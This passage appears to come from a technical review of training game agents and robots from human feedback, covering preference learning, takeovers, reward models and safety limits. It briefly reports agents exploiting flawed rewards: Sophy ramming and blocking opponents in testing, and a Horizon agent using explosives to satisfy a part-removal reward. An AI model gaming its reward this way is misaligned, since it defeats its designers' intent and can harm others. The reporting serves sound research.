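The instructions for the last two also prohibited harming the village, for example by attacking villagers, damaging houses or taking animals from existing pens. People can easily apply such a rule even though it is very hard to write as a formula.

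Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to chess's Elo, turned thousands of these choices into scores. Teams could train their agents however they liked, but the organisers then retrained the leading entries with at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of computing.

Agents built with imitation and hand-written code won both years. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first-placed team, KAIROS, trained an image classifier on about 82,000 pictures that people had labelled by content, such as water or a cave. The team combined the classifier with a navigation policy copied from human play and with scripts for the remaining steps. KAIROS also won the prize for human-like behaviour, which was based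 on judges' comparisons of the agents. The runner-up relied on imitation alone.

The third-placed team, NotYourRL, implemented the method from Ibarz's group but ran short of time, so it used a program instead of people to generate the preferences. The program ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 per cent accuracy in all four tasks, but the agent's behaviour did not visibly improve, and the team left the reward model out of its final entry. A network could learn to distinguish experts from beginners using these labels without learning what makes a good waterfall.

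In 2022 the organisers encouraged teams to start from VPT, a large model that OpenAI had trained on videos to play Minecraft. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning team, GoUp, again combined scripts with networks that recognised caves, animals and flat ground. The second team's agent searched the recordings for the situation most like its own and copied what the human had done next. The third team refined plain imitation. Two other teams, one of them KAIROS, worked on learning from preferences and won research prizes. Their average scores of −0.36 and −0.38 were no better than the −0.32 of the organisers' imitation baseline. GoUp scored 0.73, and two human experts scored 2.17 and 2.43.

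People thus judged every agent in the contest, but none of the winners was trained on human judgements. The contest was a weak test of preference learning, though, because even at the Atari pace of 750 comparisons an hour, ten hours of feedback would yield only 7,500 labels for four much harder tasks.

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team worked on a far larger scale in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022). The team trained agents in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house where one player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions and another, the solver, carries them out or answers. A setter might say "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub". The agents played the solver and first learned by imitating people in that role. Raters then watched recordings of the agents working with human setters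 and marked each moment when an agent made progress or a mistake. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per five-minute episode.

The team treated each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same episode. It did not ask raters to compare two episodes, because free-form conversations in different rooms about different tasks have too little in common. If a rater marks progress between time t and a later time t′, she prefers the situation at t′. A network estimates a utility U for the episode up to each moment and fits these preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the two moments' utilities in place of two clips' total rewards.

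The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, U(t + 1) − U(t). Suppose picking up the tissue roll raises the utility from 0.5 to 1.5, and dropping it brings the utility back to 0.5. The agent gains 1 and then loses 1, so repeating the cycle earns nothing. An agent rewarded directly with a trainer's praise, by contrast, can fall into loops that keep earning reward.

The agent practiced by acting freely while the program replayed a human setter's recorded instructions. People didn't have to take part in the training, but the agent couldn't get answers to clarifying questions. The agent also continued to imitate human play.

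People's judgements both trained and tested this agent. In live five-minute sessions, human setters judged 89 per cent of its interactions successful. That was about 93 per cent of the success rate for people in the solver's role, and significantly better than the rate for an agent trained by imitation alone. Abramson and colleagues also trained an agent on programmed rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. It did well on these but poorly on 162 situations taken from real sessions in which people had tried to challenge the agent. Training on programmed rewards could therefore teach an agent to pass the programmed tests without making it very useful to a person.

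Repeating the cycle of feedback and training helped further. On the instruction to build a tower, a second round brought the agent above the human success rate. The gains were larger for movement than for answering questions. Because raters tend to mark immediate progress, an agent may avoid a step that they often mark as a mistake, such as taking a stack apart, even when the instruction requires it.

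### Starting from recorded human play

An agent trained to imitate many players also learns their bad habits, and does what the designer wants only some of the time. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in Bleeding Edge, a team combat game. Players start on a small island and leave it by one of three jumppads, which launch them to different parts of the map. The researchers wanted an agent that always took the pad they chose. They followed the same steps used to train language models: imitate a large body of human behaviour, fine-tune on a small set of good examples, fit a reward model to preferences, then apply reinforcement learning.

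After initial training on 9,875 hours of recorded human play, the agent reached one of the pads in 56 per cent of its attempts. Fine-tuning on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89 per cent, spread fairly evenly over the three pads. A program then ranked the agent's runs, putting those that reached the chosen pad first, those that reached another pad second and those that reached none last, with quicker runs ahead of slower ones. A reward model trained on only about 100 of these comparisons ranked new pairs correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could supply that many comparisons in under an hour, but here the program supplied them all, so the agent learned from human play but not from human judgements.

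After about a day of practice, the agent consistently took the left pad when the reward favoured it, but it succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time when the goal was the right pad. The fine-tuning was the cause. Of the fine-tuned agent's runs that reached the right pad, only 1 per cent had begun from the right-hand starting points, so in the half of episodes that began there, the agent rarely did anything the reward model could reinforce. The researchers fixed this by fine-tuning again, on the 20 per cent of runs that the reward model scored highest, before starting the reinforcement learning. A reward can only strengthen behaviour that the agent sometimes shows, and fine-tuning on good examples can narrow the range of that behaviour as well as improve it.

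The reward model worked better when it started from image features the agent had already learned than when it started from random ones. The DeepMind team also began its reward model from an agent that had learned by imitation. Ibarz's group had found that copying parts of the agent into the reward model made training unstable. One possible reason for the difference is that their agents had at most about an hour and a half of human play to learn from, while the Bleeding Edge agent had more than a year.

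### Sportsmanship and human-like movement

Racing drivers follow an etiquette that no rulebook defines exactly. In official races, human stewards watch replays and penalise drivers according to the circumstances. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that had to race under such stewards in a PlayStation driving game. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* explains that the agent could detect that it had touched another car, but not whether it was to blame or whether the contact was bad enough for a penalty.

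The researchers therefore replaced the steward's judgement with rough rules that a computer could apply. They penalised collisions, as well as common situations in which a driver is usually at fault, such as running into the car in front. As with the spill penalty for the robot with the hot drink, too small a penalty makes the agent reckless. Too large a penalty makes it hold back, so a racing agent may not overtake even where a steward would have blamed the other driver for any collision.

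In tests about a week before its first public race, in July 2021, Sophy crashed into opponents on purpose and blocked them aggressively. Testers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, warned that it would be disqualified for driving like that, as Sony AI recalled five years after the work appeared. The team rewrote the penalties and trained new agents within a week. Four copies of Sophy then lost to four leading human drivers by 86 points to 70, according to Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion*. Sony AI's Michael Spranger told Digital Trends that the agent had become too timid.

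Sophy won the rematch that October, but better penalties can't explain all of the improvement. The team had also given it a larger neural network, and Sony AI notes that an agent's competitive behaviour depends on its skill and training opponents as well as its reward. An agent that has practised only against cautious drivers, for instance, may not have learned how to respond to a bold one.

The researchers changed Sophy's penalties by hand because of the testers' warning, and the stewards ruled on the finished agent's driving, but nobody fitted a reward model to either group's decisions. Later work aimed to make Sophy drive more like a person and be more fun to race. In a Sony AI (2022) announcement, the driver Takuma Miyazono said that racing it was becoming "almost like driving against another human being".

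*Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) tested that kind of impression in a controlled study. The researchers started with two agents that could find their way across a game map but that judges in an earlier study had told apart from people. They saw the agents swing the camera wildly, run into walls and sometimes move too slowly, so they added a penalty for each fault and gave a new agent finer control over its turns.

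Each judge then watched six pairs of videos, with a person in one video of each pair and an agent in the other, and chose which of the two moved more like a human would in the real world. With either of the old agents, the typical judge picked the person 83 per cent of the time. With the new agent, the typical judge picked the person 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. All three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the goal, so a difference in skill doesn't explain the result.

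The judges explained their choices by citing smooth movement, a clear sense of purpose, avoiding obstacles and responding to the surroundings. Some mentioned only a feeling, or compared the video with how they play themselves. They looked for the same qualities in people and machines, and decided by whether those qualities were present.

These judges only tested the new agent, although the earlier verdicts had prompted its redesign. The study does not separate the effect of the penalties from that of the finer turns. Each judge assessed only six pairs, so a median of 50 per cent means the typical judge got three right, a coarse measure of how well the agent passes for a person.

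### Playing the way a user likes

Different players want different behaviour from the same agent, so a single reward can't satisfy them all. One answer is to prepare several styles and let the user choose. *MarioMix* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) uses 11 reward functions to create characters for a version of Super Mario Bros. that differ in how fast they run, how often they jump, and whether they attack enemies or collect coins. A game developer divides a level into segments, watches short clips of two characters side by side, and assigns a favourite to each segment. If neither is right, she can ask for a character similar to one of them. She can also play the level herself, and the program finds the character whose actions and positions most resemble hers.

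All the characters are trained in advance, so nobody has to wait for training. The developer's judgement tunes the mixture but can't produce a style the researchers didn't think of. Two professional developers tried the tool for 40 to 60 minutes each. When asked how close the results came to what they had imagined, they answered "some resemblance" or "very similar", and neither chose "a perfect match". They found paired clips best for a quick impression and single clips better for finding a particular feature. They also preferred five segments per level to ten, because dividing a level into ten made the clips too short to show enough of a character's style.

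Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, put many styles into one agent and let the user adjust them during play. The reward consists of a fixed part for the task and a weighted part for each style:

r(s, a; θ) = r_task(s, a) + θ₁r₁(s, a) + … + θₙrₙ(s, a)

The agent also observes the weights θ. Training varies them from one episode to the next, so the agent learns how to behave under each setting, and the user can later change them without retraining it. To cover more settings, training for one of the games also reused each stored experience with four other sets of weights, recalculating the style reward each time. Without this step, the agent won fewer fights and followed the requested styles less closely.

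In Gran Turismo 7, a user can ask the agent to save its tyres or its fuel. At the strongest setting, it drives up to 60 per cent longer before a pit stop but loses two to three seconds a lap. A negative weight on tyre saving makes it slide through corners. Another control makes the agent more or less aggressive by changing the size of the area around opponents in which it receives a penalty. This lets the user choose a balance that Sophy's designers had to settle before each race.

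Horizon Forbidden West is an action game in which a hunter uses many kinds of weapon to fight animal-like machines. The researchers ran 57,000 battles with 20 fighting styles, most of which favour a particular weapon or type of damage. The agent generally fought as requested, and it could switch weapons within a second of a new request. But as the weight on hand-to-hand fighting increased, the share of battles it won fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 40 per cent.

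Hand-written style rewards can also fail to capture what the designer meant. One style called for removing parts from the machines, but its reward counted a part as removed whether the agent detached it or blew it up. The agent learned to use explosives, which Capobianco and colleagues call "a crude strategy".

These agents were trained on style rewards written by their designers, not on human judgements. The user tunes the behaviour by changing the weights on those rewards. The battle results count damage, removed parts and wins, so they show that the agents follow a request but not that a player would enjoy the resulting behaviour.

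## What has human feedback taught physical robots?

The battles in Horizon Forbidden West took place inside a computer, so the researchers could easily run 57,000 of them. A physical robot practises in real time, wears out, and can break what it handles, and someone has to put everything back after each attempt. Christiano's method depends on practice that is easy to repeat, so researchers who work with real robots usually start from demonstrations and reuse stored attempts. Many also train offline, which means the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and the robot doesn't move until training is over.

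People's time is limited too, so each answer has to teach the robot as much as possible.

### Choosing which question to ask

One solution is to let the robot design its own questions. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) wrote a program that constructs two new trajectories for a person to compare, instead of picking them from recorded behaviour. In a driving simulator, the program learned the desired reward faster than methods that chose questions at random or did not construct their own.

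Methods of this kind need few answers because they learn only a few numbers. The reward is a weighted sum of features that researchers choose in advance, such as speed and distance from obstacles:

R(ξ) = ω₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + ωₙΦₙ(ξ)

where ξ is a trajectory, each Φ measures one feature of it, and the weights ω express how much the person cares about each. The program starts with many candidate sets of weights. After each answer, it raises the probability of the candidates that predicted the answer and lowers the probability of the rest.

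Sadigh's group chose the question expected to eliminate the most candidates, a criterion called volume removal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that this criterion can favour questions a person can't answer. Suppose a robot knows only that a person wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half means asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and she can't tell those speeds apart. They also proved that a choice between two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score under volume removal, although her answer would teach the robot nothing. The criterion had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at some other question.

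Bıyık and colleagues replaced it with information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer | ω)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. An answer that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has 0. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be of her own answer, averaged over the preferences she might have. So a good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

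Suppose the robot with the hot drink thinks the person is equally likely to want it to pass at 0.5 or 1.5 metres per second. It could ask her to compare any of these pairs:

| Pair of clips | Chance she picks the first if she likes slow passes | Chance if she likes fast passes | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Her uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 1.05 m/s | 55% | 45% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
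| 0.5 or 1.5 m/s | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| A clean pass or a collision with her chair | 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Volume removal rates the first two pairs equally, because the robot can't predict her answer to either. Information gain rates the second clearly higher, because if she picks the slow clip in that pair, the probability that she likes slow passes rises from 50 to 95 per cent. The collision question is easy for her, but the robot can already predict her answer.

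The group also gave each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer. The robot stops asking when no remaining question would provide information that outweighs its penalty.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both criteria with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen with each criterion, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from their answers to those questions. The researchers did not run that comparison on the Fetch because computing its best trajectories would have taken too long.

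Later work made this process even more efficient. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) starts with demonstrations, then uses questions to refine what the robot learned. Biyik and Anari (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, select several questions at once, so the person doesn't have to wait for a new calculation after every answer. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that learning every weight exactly can waste questions. If the robot would take the same route whether the person cares twice or three times as much about distance as about speed, it doesn't need to find out which.

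### Letting people name what matters

Active questions can't reveal a concern that the researchers left out of the features. Without a feature for hygiene, no choice of clips will teach the robot to keep its fingers off the food. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let the people who compare the clips also name the qualities to compare.

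One task in Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) was to move a piece of toast from a tray to a plate. The robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, or use the spatula but drop the toast. It is hard to say which attempt is better overall, and different answers would give the reward model contradictory labels. In FPL, an annotator watches two complete attempts side by side, types in qualities such as "speed" or "hygiene", and chooses the better attempt for each one. If she calls a tie on a quality, the program drops that label.

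A single reward model, which is a pretrained vision-language model, learns from all these labels. It receives the camera images and a question such as "What is the score for speed?" Training fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the two attempts' scores on each quality.

Because the quality is part of the question, the model can use what it has already learned about language to treat "speed" and "fast" as similar. Training a separate reward model for each quality would need a fixed list of qualities, and two names for the same quality could not share labels.

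The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a pretrained vision and language model adapted to turn images and an instruction into movements. Torne's group trained it to imitate every recorded attempt, good or bad, with that attempt's scores written into the instruction. For example, an instruction might be to put the toast on the plate with a speed of 0.5 and a hygiene of −2.1, where 0 is average. The policy learns which behaviour goes with which scores, so a user can later ask for high scores on everything. The robot then makes new attempts, annotators compare them, and the cycle repeats.

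The researchers tested FPL on four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The table gives success rates in per cent. The first comparison method imitates the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts. The second learns from a single overall preference per pair, but trains its policy the same way as FPL.

| Task | Imitation with successful attempts added | Overall preferences | FPL |
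|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 65 | 77 | 94 |
| Put toast on a plate | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Fold shorts | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 29 | 19 | 81 |
| Average | 37 | 34 | 75 |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points above that of imitation, the next best method. More labels can't explain FPL's lead over overall preferences, because the researchers collected about as many labels for both methods on three of the tasks. Matching the number on the shorts task would have taken too long, so they spent more time labelling for overall preferences than for FPL.

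The cube task inflates FPL's lead. The main qualities in that task were the three bowls themselves, so an FPL user can request a particular bowl. A policy trained on overall quality can't take that request, and it places the cube almost at random. Without the cube task, FPL averages 73 per cent and imitation 40, a gap of 33 points.

Only the toast task fully tested letting people name the qualities, because the researchers fixed the list in advance for the other three. Annotators compared 295 pairs of toast attempts and gave about 1,477 labels under 41 names. The researchers grouped the names, many of them synonyms, into six topics. The policy used five qualities: speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and the quality of the plating. Overall preferences also did worst on this task, which fits the argument that people find such attempts hard to rank on a single scale.

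Judging several qualities at once also saves time, because the annotator watches each pair only once. Each label took a little over half as long to give as an overall preference.

In one simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the recordings showed only slow placements on the right and both fast and slow ones on the left. FPL combined speed with the correct peg and placed the nut in about 250 steps, while the policies trained on overall preferences took about 390. In another simulation, the robot had to put two objects away in the correct order. FPL succeeded 84 per cent of the time and the policies trained on overall preferences 79 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Treating qualities separately therefore seems to help most when they conflict or when users want to adjust them.

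FPL still needs people to label new attempts and choose the target scores, and the policy responds only to qualities included in its training instructions. On the table-setting task, policies that learned only from success put the plates in the right places but often dropped them, a fault that a score for carefulness can correct. But a high target score doesn't guarantee that the robot will break nothing, so other researchers set separate limits on harm.

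### Learning from corrections and takeovers

People who supervise a robot often take over the controls when something goes wrong. The simplest way to use a takeover is to have the robot copy what the person did. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) and a longer version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), argue that the robot can also learn from when the person takes over and when they don't.

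Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), fits a function Q(s, a) that estimates how bad action a is in state s, and the robot takes the action with the lowest value. Three rules determine Q, where B is a fixed threshold:

- while the person leaves the robot alone, Q(s, a) ≤ B, because the behaviour is good enough
- just before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B, because the robot was getting into trouble
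- during a takeover, Q is lower for the person's action than for any other action in that state

If the user of the home robot takes over as it nears her chair, copying her actions would teach the robot how to back away. EIL would also teach it to avoid the approach that made her step in and to treat the earlier part of the trip as acceptable.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn. They counted the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad. The car learned to avoid collisions after 311 steps of expert control. With HG-DAgger, which copies only the takeovers, the car needed 223 steps but weaved from side to side. Its steering was about 60 per cent jerkier than the EIL car's, because most of its examples showed someone swerving out of trouble. A car trained simply to imitate complete demonstrations had not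 learned to avoid collisions after 1,680 steps.

In simulation, a moderate level of intervention worked best. An expert who took over too readily did more work and prevented the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, while one who rarely took over gave it too little information. When a simulated expert judged similar situations inconsistently, performance plateaued at a lower level.

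EIL treats silence as approval, whereas TAMER learns nothing from it. EIL's assumption is reasonable for a driver with her hands near the wheel. But if the user of the home robot is reading and doesn't notice the robot pass too close, EIL records the pass as good enough.

In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the policy keeps proposing actions after a person takes over the robot. At each moment of the takeover, the program records that the person preferred her action to the policy's, and training pulls the policy towards her action and away from the rejected one. At the same time, the robot learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with an image classifier giving a reward of 1 for success.

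The person's corrections may be clumsy, so the program adjusts how strongly they count in each state:

gate(s) = σ(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, robot's current action))

Q is the expected return, so higher is better, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The gate is one half when the two actions look equally good, above one half when the person's action looks better, and below one half when the robot's does. The person's old corrections therefore have less influence as the robot improves.

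The group trained a robot arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a bag of sand. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 100 per cent of attempts on the bell, 70 per cent on the ball and 68 per cent on the sandbag. Two of the five rival methods also reached 100 per cent on the bell. The best rival reached 46 per cent on the ball and 66 per cent on the sandbag, so the group's method had a clear lead only on the ball.

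In a further test with the sandbag, the person only moved the arm away from danger instead of guiding it back towards a good path. The success rate of the best rival, which partly imitates the corrections, fell from 66 to 30 per cent, while that of the new method, which learns from comparisons, fell from 68 to 52. Someone can therefore teach the robot to avoid a dangerous position without knowing the best way to do the task.

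Corrections alone were not enough. On the bell task, the method succeeded only 34 per cent of the time without the success reward, and 76 per cent when the researchers fixed the gate at one half. But in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) train mobile robots from takeovers and demonstrations with no reward, so whether corrections are enough may depend on the task.

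The gate can undervalue corrections made for reasons other than success. Q measures only success, with earlier success worth more, so it doesn't reflect that a person took over because the robot came too close to her. If passing close to her delivers the drink sooner, the robot's action gets a higher Q value than hers, and the gate reduces the weight of her correction. Mo's tasks didn't test this, because a good correction on all three also made success more likely.

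Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used takeovers on a much larger scale in *π∗0.6*. They trained a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then had it practise folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and experts took over during some attempts.

A second network, the value function, learns from the labels to predict how many steps remain until success, and gives failed attempts a very low value. The program uses these predictions to judge each action. Suppose the network predicts 40 more steps to fold a shirt, and ten steps later it predicts 25 more. The robot is now on course to finish in 35 steps instead of 40, so its actions have an advantage of 5. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the program adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the training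 example; otherwise, it adds "Advantage: negative". It always marks an expert's corrections as positive. The VLA learns to imitate both kinds of action, and the researchers then run it with the positive label.

Practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. The robot succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on every task except varied laundry. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

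Some of these gains needed no takeovers. In one test, the robot practised folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, with only labels for whether each attempt succeeded, and its successes per hour rose by 50 per cent. In another, a shirt counted as correctly folded only if the collar faced up. Two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections raised the success rate to 97 per cent. Amin and colleagues explain that a takeover interrupts the robot, that even experts correct it inconsistently, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as overall speed. They use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone.

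The three methods interpret the same event differently:

| Method | The robot acts alone | Just before a takeover | During a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | Good enough | Bad | The person's action is the best one |
| OHP-RL | Judged by task success | Judged by task success | The person's action is better than the robot's |
| π∗0.6 | Judged by predicted time to success | Judged by predicted time to success | The person's action is good |

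### Rating quality: peeling with a knife

*How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot arm was taught to peel fruit and vegetables with an ordinary knife. The boundary between skin and flesh is hard to detect, and a peeled apple can be better or worse in many ways, whereas a shirt is either folded correctly or not.

The robot first learned to imitate 50 to 200 peeling strokes that a person had performed by remote control. One expert then rated the recordings, putting each half-second of peeling into one of six thickness categories and scoring the whole peel for qualities such as smoothness and continuity. A reward model learned to predict a weighted sum of the two ratings.

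The researchers kept the original policy fixed and trained a small second network to add corrections to its movements. This network learned to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that earned high rewards. It learned entirely from existing recordings, so the researchers needed no more apples until the final test.

The corrections raised the success rate on apples from 60 to 100 per cent and the average quality score from 3.8 to 7.1. On potatoes, the success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent and the average quality score from 5.9 to 7.3. Each figure comes from only five trials, so the higher success rate on potatoes reflects just one more successful peel.

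The robot needed both kinds of rating. With thickness alone, it succeeded on 40 per cent of apples. With the overall score alone, it succeeded on none, which was worse than with no extra training. The overall score covers a whole peel, so it doesn't show which movements were good, and thickness doesn't capture breaks or rough patches. Reducing the reward at each step to good or bad also cut success to zero on both foods.

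Lin's group used ratings, although earlier research on games and simulated robots had favoured comparisons because people find it hard to rate consistently. Consistency was easier here because a single expert followed written criteria. On recordings not used in its training, the reward model ordered pairs as the expert did more than 90 per cent of the time. This shows agreement with one person, and the model would need new ratings to suit someone who prefers a thicker, faster peel. The researchers also set the weights by hand for each type of produce.

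### Can a model do the labelling?

All of these projects needed people to judge new recordings for each task. Several groups have tried to avoid this by building general reward models, which estimate how well any robot is doing from a video and the instruction it was given.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained one on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. For expert demonstrations, the model learns to predict progress, which the researchers assume rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This doesn't work for failures, because a robot may pick up a cup, drop it and pick it up again. The researchers therefore added comparisons, which a program generates in three ways:

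- it ranks an expert's recording above a failed attempt at the same task
- it shows two recordings of different tasks and ranks the one that matches the instruction higher
- it ranks a normal recording above a version in which part of the video runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work

None of these comparisons required a new human judgement. NotYourRL's Minecraft agent had learned from similar automatic rankings without visibly improving, but Robometer has far more varied recordings, including many real failures. Robometer was 32 per cent better than earlier reward models at telling successful attempts from poor ones. Robots trained with it, or on data selected with it, succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative.

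*RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision and language models on recordings of real robots, with labels that people had checked. An 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge robots was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general models. As of January 2026, even the leading general models were much less reliable with some robots and scenes than with others. The paper also found that small mistakes in the reward could noticeably affect what a robot learned, and that robots performed better when trained with a more accurate reward model. *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites newer reward models from July and August.

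These models can now do much of the work of judging whether a robot is making progress and whether it has succeeded, but Amin's group relied on people to label each attempt a success or a failure. People still provide the demonstrations, record which attempts failed, and check the labels that researchers use to test the models.

General reward models are a weaker substitute for human feedback when the manner of doing the task matters. Torne and colleagues criticise them for measuring progress and ignoring other qualities. Robometer's progress targets, for instance, rise at the same steady rate in every expert demonstration, whether the demonstrator carried a drink around a chair or brushed past someone's elbow. A model could learn to score hygiene or carefulness, as FPL's does, but FPL's model learned those scores from people who had watched the robot handle toast.

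## How are safety limits built into training?

Designers need a way to limit harm, because a high score for carefulness doesn't define how much harm is too much. They can subtract a penalty from the reward, cap a separate count of harm, install a filter that overrides dangerous actions, or write rules in plain language for a model to follow.

### What the workplace demands

In factories, the limits come from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. One of its two main ways for a person to share space with a moving robot is speed and separation monitoring, which requires the robot to be able to stop before it and the person can meet. Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second and needs half a second to detect someone and stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres and the arm covers at most 0.5, so the arm must start to stop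 while the person is still 1.3 metres away, plus a margin for outstretched hands and sensor errors.

Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but the contact must stay below limits that depend on the part of the body touched. A companion document, ISO/TS 15066, generally allows twice as much force for a brief knock as for a steady squeeze.

The standard covers how a robot is used as well as the machine itself. According to *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, a commentary on the 2025 US edition, only an actual application can be confirmed as safe. The same arm may be safe with a sponge and dangerous with a knife. The commentary contrasts this with Gemini Robotics 2, a single model released in July 2026 that controls three different robot set-ups. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that should stop work when a person enters their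 operating area, but warns that this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

A force limit applies to every contact, but reinforcement learning improves an average over many runs. This mismatch affects every method that relies on training alone.

### A penalty inside the reward

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot arm to pick small objects out of a person's open palm, which makes some contact unavoidable. The limit for force on the hand was 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. The robot earns 500 points for reaching the object, and the safety part of the reward is 50 minus the force in newtons. A 10-newton touch therefore earns 40 points, and an 80-newton blow loses 30.

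Without the safety term, 52 per cent of simulated attempts exceeded the limit. Adding the term cut this to 13 per cent without slowing the robot. Doubling its weight made the robot overcautious, until the researchers also added terms for smooth movement and smaller steps near the hand. The final version exceeded the limit in 0.2 per cent of attempts and completed the task in about 87 per cent. Two standard algorithms that cap a separate penalty completed the task in only 33 and 56 per cent of attempts.

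A penalty can therefore work well when researchers can tune it for one task. But even with the doubled weight, an 80-newton blow that reaches the object scores 500 − 60 = 440 points, far more than not reaching it. The robot learned to be gentle because a gentle pick-up was possible and scored higher. If it could reach the object only by hitting the hand hard, this reward would favour hitting it. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot arms to avoid obstacles, argues more generally that a fixed penalty sets no boundary, so training can still favour a run with a high enough reward, however much harm it does.

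### A separate cost with a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c(s, a), which counts harm, and a limit d. Training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where E means the average over runs. The designer no longer has to decide how many points a collision is worth, only how many collisions are acceptable.

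Ordinary reinforcement learning can't handle a limit directly, so most methods turn it into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Consider the lowest value that L can take for a given policy as λ varies. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L without end. If the policy respects the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The policy with the highest of these lowest values is therefore the best one that respects the limit. Training approximates it by improving the policy for the current λ and then updating λ with a step size η:

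λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The penalty grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below.

Suppose the home robot with the hot drink has two policies. Policy A earns 10 points a trip and bumps someone on 30 per cent of trips. Policy B is slower, earns 8 points a trip and bumps someone on 5 per cent of trips. The limit is 10 per cent.

| λ | L for policy A: 10 − 0.20λ | L for policy B: 8 + 0.05λ |
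|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 12 | 7.6 | 8.6 |

The two score the same at λ = 8, and B scores higher once λ exceeds 8. A fixed penalty of more than 8 points per bump would lead to the same choice, but the designer would have to know that number in advance.

With a step size of 1, λ rises by 0.20 after each update under policy A and takes about 40 updates to reach 8. Once policy B takes over, the cost is below the limit, so λ falls and A soon replaces B. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists such swings among the method's well-known weaknesses.

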